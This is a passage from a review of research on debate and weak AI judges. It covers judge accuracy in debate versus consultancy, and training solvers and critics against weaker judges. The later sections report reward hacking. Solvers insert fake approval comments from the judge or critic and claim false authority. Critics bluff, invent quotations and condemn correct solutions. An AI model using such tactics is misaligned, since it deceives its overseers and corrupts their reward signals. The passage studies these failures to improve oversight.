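which gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Using stronger judges doesn't seem to restore their independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, and found correlated errors between the two kinds even with each vendor's more capable versions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. But the paper can't say how many of these were real errors, since some may reflect unstated marking conventions or cases on which the human raters disagreed.

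## Debates in which stronger models argue before a weaker judge

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In debate, the extra model instead argues against an answer while the original judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents would train by playing against copies of themselves. Most experiments since then have used a weaker model as the judge instead of a person.

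### Why debate might help a weaker judge

A more skilled model can make its wrong answers more convincing when it argues alone, but in a debate it faces an equally skilled opponent. Suppose a policy presents a forty-line proof with a mistake in line 23. A weak judge may be unable to follow the proof, but the opponent can point to line 23, so the judge has only one line to check. In OpenAI's description of the method, debaters who disagree can move to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach a claim the judge can decide directly. Stronger debaters should find the faulty line more often, so the judge could become more accurate as the capability gap widens.

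Debate works only if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. A skilled debater might spread an error over so many steps that its opponent can't isolate it, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem. Stronger debaters don't help the judge if extra skill helps the wrong side as much as the right one, and they make the judge's decisions worse if it helps the wrong side more.

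In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) give each debater one Elo rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the side with the right answer, which depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If they are equal, the judge is right half the time, however persuasive the model is. A 200-point advantage for the right side raises that to 76%. Better debaters therefore improve the judge's accuracy only if their rating for right answers rises faster than their rating for wrong ones.

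### Human debaters

Early tests used people as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a short story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without having read it. Two studies from 2022, one with a single turn of argument and the other with two, found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues hired competitive debaters from New York University's team for their 2023 study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The study also introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. In a 2024 talk about this research, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. This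 suggests that debaters need a certain level of skill before debate helps the judge, although GPT-4 and student debaters differ in more than skill.

### Model debaters who have read the story

Khan and colleagues succeeded with model debaters in the same setting. The stories were science fiction, about 7,000 tokens long, and each question had the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater had 150 words per turn and a consultant had 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way.

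The capability gap here was a difference in access to the story. The judge was often the same model as the debaters, GPT-4-Turbo, so these results provide little evidence about judges that reason less well than the debaters.

Khan and colleagues made a debater more persuasive by having it write up to 32 arguments and keeping the one that scored highest. This method, called best-of-N, is the one Gao and colleagues used with answers. The score was the probability that GPT-4-Turbo, without the story, would choose the debater's answer after reading the argument next to a one-line dummy reply. Having a model criticize an argument so that the debater could revise it raised persuasiveness less. Khan and colleagues then rated 20 debaters, built from four models, in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Neither the selection nor the overall ratings used the correct answers, so the process optimized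 for the judge's approval, as training does, but much more weakly.

The table gives the judges' accuracy with the most persuasive experts.

| | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a judge given neither the story nor a debate.

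Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and the judge's accuracy rose with their rating. With consultants, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive, because optimization helped those arguing for wrong answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so they have more room to improve when arguing for the wrong side. It is less clear why the same imbalance doesn't ruin debate, but the opponent's quotations may expose the more persuasive false arguments too.

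Accuracy also rose with the debaters' rating when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, so the trend wasn't limited to a judge as capable as the best debater. But GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill, and its verdicts distinguished more sharply between good and bad debaters. In longer debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, became much less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. With consultants instead of debaters, stronger judges were hardly more accurate than weaker ones.

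Much of the judge's accuracy came from verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell, because a debater could invent a version of the story that supported its answer. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy was higher than with both, so in this setting free argument helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

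The human judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. They chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In two thirds of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. In the consultancies, they mostly went wrong because they couldn't get the damaging evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

### A judge that believed its consultant

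The fall in accuracy with better consultants is less informative than it looks. Michael says the model judge in this experiment believed its consultant about 90% of the time, and he considers such a judge far too exploitable.

A judge that agrees with nearly every consultant can't do well. Suppose it hears 100 consultants, 50 arguing for right answers and 50 for wrong ones, and agrees with 90. Even if it agrees with all 50 who are right, it must also agree with 40 who are wrong, so it gets at most 50 + 10 = 60 questions right. As its rate of agreement approaches 100%, its accuracy approaches 50%, whatever the consultants say. A judge in a debate has to disagree with one debater on every question, so the same readiness to believe lowers its accuracy much less.

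Arnesen, Rein and Michael addressed this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by training a judge to give calibrated confidence, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to win debates about hidden stories, and measured the debaters' skill by win rate against other versions from the same training. Michael reports that debate was the only protocol they tested in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate. The upward trend for debate therefore also appears with a less credulous judge, but the downward trend for consultancy may depend a good deal on the judge that Khan and colleagues used.

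A third method of making debaters more persuasive gave a similar result. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved the debaters' prompts over 15 generations, keeping those that won. Average ratings rose by 100 to 150 points in the first five generations, and the judge was again more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. By the paper's own account, this is relatively weak evidence that the best possible debating would reveal the truth.

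### Judges that can read everything the debaters can

In their 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without information hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three of these, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, the debaters had no extra information. The ninth contained questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models of different strength acted as judges.

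Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with a harder baseline, in which the judge answers the question alone, and lists the judges from weakest to strongest.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
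| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped only one of the four, and the evidence for that is weak because a p-value of 0.037 could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to benefit from the debates, while Pro 1.5 was already as capable as the debaters. That leaves a middle range in which the debaters have knowledge the judge lacks and the judge can still follow their arguments, but the gain was small or absent there too.

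Khan and colleagues had run into the same problem in preliminary tests. GPT-4 debaters did not help a Claude 2 judge on general-knowledge questions. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten datasets.

Debater skill also mattered less than in the debates about stories. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 with best-of-4, using only their opening arguments. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. When the article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. When nothing was hidden, the debaters had similar ratings and the judge's accuracy barely changed. Best-of-4 raised a debater's rating but did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy.

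The judge in this comparison was Pro 1.5, which is at least as strong as all the debaters, so a stronger debater narrowed the capability gap. Results were roughly similar with the weaker Pro 1.0 as judge, but both setups provide little evidence about debaters much stronger than their judge.

The right side's advantage may come from the debaters' training rather than from the truth being easier to defend. All these debaters were trained in ways that encourage honesty, and both research teams warn that this may handicap a model told to argue for a falsehood. Khan and colleagues saw debaters concede when assigned the wrong answer, especially on factual questions where a convincing false argument is hard to write. These concessions make the judge look accurate, but a policy trained to win would presumably stop conceding.

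### When the expert chooses its side

Assigning wrong answers at random makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because a policy normally argues for the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. These answers were right 88% of the time with hidden articles, 84% with nothing hidden, and 71% for image questions. The researchers did the same analysis for debate, where one debater was assigned its preferred answer and its opponent the other.

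The judge found a consultant equally convincing whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was a little worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Debate often gave no higher overall accuracy than consultancy, and it gave lower accuracy with weaker judges.

Consultancy and debate can give equal accuracy but very different false-positive rates (FPRs), because the expert rarely chooses a wrong answer. In an example with invented acceptance rates, the expert is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge that accepts 95% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, gets about 81 questions right. A judge that accepts 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones in debate gets about 79 right, but its FPR is 50% instead of 95%. A developer who wants answers might choose consultancy, but one who wants a reward for training should prefer debate, since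 rewarding an accepted error trains the policy to repeat it.

### A critic that marks better than the judge

Those experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returns to tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge, with newer models and a different kind of debate. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid problems that test abstract reasoning. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions, and the weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argues alone for the same solution.

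They score the judge with macro-F1, which averages one score for recognizing right answers and another for recognizing wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 scores are 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. Macro-F1 therefore penalizes a judge that agrees with everyone. The next table gives the share of problems each model solves alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate.

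| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

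The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefit. On code, the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points), but only the Qwen pair gained clearly (7.3 points with a simpler prompt). The pair with Qwen3-4B as judge has a wider gap, 13.2 points, and gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues find that a different gap explains the results. Debate helped when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic and judge were about equally good at this.

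The judge also had to check the critic's objections. In the successful pairings it did so, for instance by tracing the input on which the critic said the program would fail. In the other two pairings, judges' rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken, and they mostly summarized the disagreement.

Where debate worked, it lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique produced nearly all of this improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

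The rule proposed by Elasky and colleagues deserves caution because it rests on only five pairings, three successes and two failures, and they call it a hypothesis. The three successful pairings are also the most capable, and neither condition held in the two that failed, so the experiment can't show whether each condition is necessary. A critic no better than the judge could still help if it made different mistakes, but models from one family probably make many of the same mistakes.

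This critic is free to agree, so it is more like an additional grader than an opponent. In the discussion under a related post, *when does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter objects that the method sounds like a grader with extra steps, and the respondent concedes that it is not adversarial. The results therefore support giving a weak judge a stronger critic's opinion, but don't show what happens when a critic tries to win with a false objection.

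### Selecting the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 blog post by Gould and colleagues, uses a critic that must always attack. Unlike the earlier studies, which measure whether debate makes the judge more accurate, it measures whether selecting the solutions that win debates gives more accurate solutions.

The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination from 0 to 1 for how likely the solution was to be correct. Each question took more than 52,000 calls to Sonnet, which cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions from programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

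For each solution, the critic first favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The proposer then favours solutions whose scores remain highest after critique. Suppose that, without critiques, the judge gives a wrong program 0.9 and a right one 0.8. Selecting by those scores picks the wrong program. If the best critiques lower the wrong program's score to 0.3 and the right one's to 0.6, selection picks the right program.

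Having all the samples in advance lets the researchers vary the pressure on each side without generating anything new. If a player draws n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the item ranked r-th from the bottom is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one wins 1 − (49/50)^10 of the time, or about 18%. With n = 20, it wins about 33%. A larger n therefore selects more strongly for the judge's errors.

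With no critic, more pressure on the proposer raised its scores on the programming problems but made the selected programs less accurate. Adding a critic lowered the scores and raised accuracy. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on programs and puzzles but worsened them on Lean proofs. Letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the debate used was less effective than debate on programs and puzzles, but more effective on Lean proofs.

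Selecting better critiques made no measurable difference overall, with or without a rebuttal. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques, and little came from choosing the harshest. But the tests could have missed a small effect, and heavy selection leaves only a few critiques to use, which makes the estimates noisy.

One of the post's examples shows that selection can reward a critique for a false calculation. A program uses a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. For the smallest network with two branches, the formula gives 6. An ordinary critique also gave 6 and found no fault, and the judge scored the program 0.59. A stronger critique gave 4 and presented this as a decisive counterexample, which brought the score to zero. Both critiques are wrong. The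 correct value is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and reaching the other takes 4 more steps on average. The program does fail, but the judge rejected it because of a false calculation. A critic that makes the same kind of error about a correct program could persuade the judge to reject that program too.

The setup favours such errors because the critics had no private reasoning and the judge answered with one word. Letting the judge reason changed little in the programming test, except that selection with no critic became more accurate. On one programming problem where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, applying stronger selection to the critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. Selection among 50 samples is also much weaker than reinforcement learning, which can teach a critic tricks that work on every question.

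### When the debaters' lead helps the judge

Stronger debaters help a weaker judge when they can supply something the judge lacks but can check once it is pointed out, such as a verified quotation from a hidden story or an input on which a program fails. A judge can apparently benefit from debate even if it is far worse than the debaters at solving problems, as long as it can check an objection. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but still gained 14 points from debate, probably because checking a critic's specific objection against a proposed grid is much easier than finding the rule. Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate, although it solved half its programming problems.

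The same lead does harm when only one side has it. In consultancy, for example, a more persuasive expert mainly gets the judge to accept more wrong answers. The lead also does harm when the judge can't check the debaters' arguments, because longer debates then only create more chances to mislead it, as happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the debaters have no advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones, a debate adds text without adding information.

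Neither the gap account nor the judge account fully fits these results. Under the gap account, a judge should do worse as the models arguing before it get stronger, but in debates about hidden stories it did better. The judge account rightly emphasizes checking, but it leaves out the critic, whose lead over the judge seems to determine whether there is anything worth checking. Before relying on a debate, a developer can measure the critic's lead by having the critic and the judge mark the same solutions, and can measure the judge's checking by seeing whether it tests the critic's objections or repeats them. Elasky and colleagues propose this kind of audit, but it needs problems with known answers, and they leave open whether a critic and judge that pass on code would also pass on essays or research plans.

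## Training against a judge weaker than the policy, with and without an opponent

In most of the debates described so far, nobody trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so they had little chance to learn which arguments persuade that judge. Such training could make debate more useful by teaching debaters to find real errors, or less useful by teaching them to exploit the judge.

### The first trained debaters

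Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies of the debater argued for opposite answers, each writing one argument without seeing the other's. Each copy's main reward was the judge's preference for its answer over the other's, which made that reward zero-sum. The judge trained at the same time on the correct answers.

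On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while the accuracy of a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters probably contributed little to the rise. Each figure averages over debaters of every strength, so the rise reflects changes in the judge, and Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy. However, accuracy was lower when one debater was much better than the other.

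In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained 8B Llama 3 models to debate while keeping the judge fixed. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was a much stronger model than the debaters but couldn't read the story they were debating. It was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from example transcripts. There was no such gain from training consultants, which argue without an opponent.

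Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from showing the judge both sides. With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised accuracy to 72%, and showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%. Debate, which also let each side answer the other, reached 77%. But single-turn debates, where neither side can reply, gave equally accurate verdicts, so rebuttal seems to have contributed little.

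The opponent did change what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones, while trained consultants mostly repeated themselves. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the correlation with win rates under the original judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some arguments that worked mainly on the judge they trained against, a mild form of judge hacking.

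### A policy that overtakes its judge

In both of those studies, the judge lacked information. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge everything but used a weaker model than the policy as the judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. They used half of the problems for training and half for validation, all resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students.

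The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6% when trained without an opponent and 74.7% when trained with one. The judge didn't change, so the capability gap (the policy's accuracy minus the judge's) rose from slightly negative to a peak of about 6 points without an opponent and 8 points with one.

Kenton and colleagues compared three set-ups:

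- **Solution only.** The policy solves the problem, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Solution and critique.** A critic reads the solution and comments on it before the judge decides.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** The solver also replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The solver and the critic are the same model with different prompts, so training in either role changes the parameters they share. Each reasons privately before writing the text that the other side and the judge can see. In every set-up, the judge must rule on the solver's original final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

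The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game and gives both players the same incentives as a zero-sum one.

Averaging several of the judge's verdicts makes the reward less noisy. If the judge would accept a certain solution 75% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single verdict and 0.15 for the average of eight. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which affect all eight verdicts alike.

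To train every turn of a debate, the program picks one turn at random for each problem and samples several versions of it. It then plays out the rest of the debate from each version and uses the judge's verdicts to update the policy on that turn alone. Because the policy is rewarded for a solution only after the critic has attacked it, a trick that works on the judge brings less reward if the critic can expose it.

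### Accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth

When the policy trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy took more training steps to peak but then stayed near that level.

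This stability matters more in practice than the height of the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

For comparison, the team also trained the policy with rewards based on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's verdicts could achieve. The peaks on the validation problems were:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
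| Judge, solution only | 0.7263 |
| Judge, solution and critique | 0.7474 |
| Correct answers | 0.7730 |

The share of the performance gap that debate recovered is its gain over the solution-only set-up, divided by the gain from using the correct answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45

Debate increased the number of problems solved by about 21 per 1,000, whereas using the correct answers would have increased it by 47. Kenton and colleagues call the gain modest.

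The 45% is less certain than the gain itself because the gap in the denominator is small and depends on a single run with the correct answers. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if that run's true peak were 0.7585, the low end of its 95% interval, and 34% if the true peak were equally far above the estimate. The paper also gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

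Slower training may also explain some of the stability. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly would take longer to hack its judge even if the critic did nothing. The team also paired each player with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent and found that neither player clearly improved after about 40% of the run, which suggests that the policy had settled and was not just drifting slowly towards the same failure. A solution-only run at the same low learning rate, or a comparison at equal KL divergence, would test this more directly.

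### What the solver learned to write

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. It also wrote with unwarranted authority and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's parameters never changed, but its replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its evaluations became more superficial.

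In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver reasoned correctly that any selection of letters 1 to 7 could still be untyped, but then assumed that letter 9 is always typed next, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. The secretary may have already typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters are untyped, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all selections gives 704.

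The solver followed this with a long run of imagined approval, including "Bob can't find flaws" (the prompts call the critic Bob). The judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer. A careful student might make the same mathematical error, but the persuasion around it is crude, so it would be hard to call the whole answer subtle.

With a critic, the solver showed none of this impersonation late in training, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it minimized an expression by setting a sum of three numbers to 3.62. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that the sum could never have that value. The judge checked this at length, worked out that the three numbers would all have to be equal, which would make the sum exactly 3, and rejected the solution. In the experiments without training, whether debate helped seemed to depend on this kind of checking.

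Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the solver to deceive the judge with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. With training, it stopped obeying, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction in each set-up. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. With a weaker judge and no critic, the solver given this instruction took longer to start hacking than the solver without it, probably because it first had to learn to ignore the instruction.

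### A weaker judge and an extra round

A judge that can't solve the problems should depend more on what the debaters tell it. To test this, the team turned off the judge's chain of thought and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, the policy hacked this weakened judge faster than the standard one. The paper plots the difference as curves but doesn't quantify it.

The weakened judge's MCC was least robust with the solution alone, more robust with a critique, and most robust with a critique and rebuttal. The policy's accuracy followed the same order. With only a critique, the weakened judge was still much less robust than the standard judge. Adding a rebuttal brought the policy's accuracy nearly to the level it reached under the standard judge with a critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had not helped, presumably because that judge was already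 robust without it.

With the rebuttal, the judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's and then declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate at which MCC declines may matter more for accuracy than its level. That makes sense if many of a weak judge's errors are random, since a policy can exploit only the systematic ones.

The debaters' tactics were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. In the rebuttal, the solver answered with capitals, bold type and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides, perhaps because the rebuttal gave it a reason to doubt the bluff. In one debate, the critic vaguely questioned a correct piece of calculus, the solver explained why it was correct, and the judge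 accepted the solution.

### Did the gap do it, or the judge?

The gap account and the judge account both predict that the policy would hack the weakened judge faster, because the policy's lead over its judge grew only through the judge getting worse. Kenton and colleagues trained only one policy model. Wang's crossed design varied the policy and found little effect, but only with much smaller models and mostly with judges larger than the policy.

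Comparing the policy at different points in one run doesn't separate the two accounts either. During the run, the policy becomes more capable while the judge stays the same, and the policy fools the judge more and more, as the gap account predicts. But the policy has also trained longer against this judge, so the judge account predicts the same trend.

Two results count against the simple view that a larger capability gap makes the judge easier to fool. The policy trained with a critic reached a larger peak lead over the judge, about 8 points compared with 6, yet its judge held up better. The policy trained without a critic eventually became less accurate, which reduced its lead in solving problems, but the judge's MCC kept falling. A growing lead in mathematics therefore can't explain why the judge became easier to fool in that phase.

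The gap account could still be right if the lead that matters is in persuasion, and if the policy's accuracy reflects the answers it submitted rather than what it could solve. But the gap would then need a measure that doesn't depend on how often the judge is fooled, because otherwise no result could contradict the account.

Another experiment suggests that many of the weaknesses are in the judge rather than in particular problems. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for the policy trained on the judge's verdicts. Ways of pleasing the judge evidently carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues suggest this happens because the judge makes the same errors across all kinds of questions. The experiment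 doesn't show whether a stronger policy would find those errors sooner.

The claim that hacking gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" goes beyond these experiments, because none of them used a judge that stayed stronger than the policy. The policy was also only slightly stronger, solving 75% of problems to the judge's 67%. That gap fairly represents one generation of models supervising the next, but it provides little evidence about a policy whose solutions the judge can't follow.

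### When the critic persuades the judge

Adding a critic introduces a second model that can fool the judge. Unlike the policy, the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects solutions, including correct ones.

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The judge seems to have treated length as a sign of quality. The policy's accuracy collapsed. The false-positive rate wouldn't reveal this failure, because a judge that rejects nearly everything accepts few wrong answers. The solver also gets almost no reward for right answers, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

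The rules of the game favour the critic. It sees the solution before it writes, so it can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. The critic's reward is also 1 − r, which falls when it helps the solver win. In some runs, the prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but this lowered its reward, and by late in training it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to argue against the solution.

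As a remedy, the team limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and applied a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy and training dynamics were similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default.

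A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error in a long proof, and a word limit restricts sound explanations as much as bluffs. The errors that remain might then be the ones that take longest to explain. The experiments don't test this, and competition problems with short solutions may not be the best way to test it.

In the blog post on the same work, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic isn't a problem in itself, because the goal is better solutions. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. But they list the quality of the critiques as perhaps the most pressing limitation, because the critic so often used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject an "irrefutable"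 flaw.

With the solver frozen, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly. When rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic's ability to recognize errors was therefore not the main obstacle. The judge may have been too noisy for the critic to learn what works, or too resistant to changing its verdicts.

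The instructions probably made this harder because they required the judge to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. A judge that accepts the critic's objection may therefore still have to solve the problem itself, which removes part of the benefit debate should bring.

Other changes did not work as well as training the critic alongside the solver. In preliminary tests, debates with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than having no critic. In the best-of-n experiments by Gould and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary critiques brought most of the benefit and selecting stronger ones added little. The results may differ because selection leaves the solver's tendencies unchanged, while a solver in training can learn to get past a critic that never adapts. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up hacking,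 since the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

### Better solutions from a judge that the critic has fooled

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic did hack the judge. The solver and critic were a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out competition problems, solutions improved more with a critic than without one, though less than when training used the correct answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack the solution in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

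Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because the solver learns from differences between rewards, so even a judge that is far too harsh can push it toward right solutions. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones. The judge is then mistaken about most right solutions, but a right solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, the critic presumably erased this difference.

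Wells and colleagues also used the Qwen3 model itself as the judge. The critic's tactics affected this judge in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. Like the weakened-judge experiment, this comparison changes both the judge's quality and the gap, so it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. But it shows that a judge as capable as the debaters can still be vulnerable to the critic.

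Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two studies to the problems, most of which the Qwen3 model could already solve and judge before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit on critiques may also matter, because 768 tokens allow a critique several times longer than 150 words. The results that Wells and colleagues present come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that a critic can learn such tactics than of how often it will.

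Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models, since the critic gains only from rejection and always speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the solver shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. If these changes worked, the critic might not need a word limit, but they might instead push the critic towards bluffs that are harder to expose.
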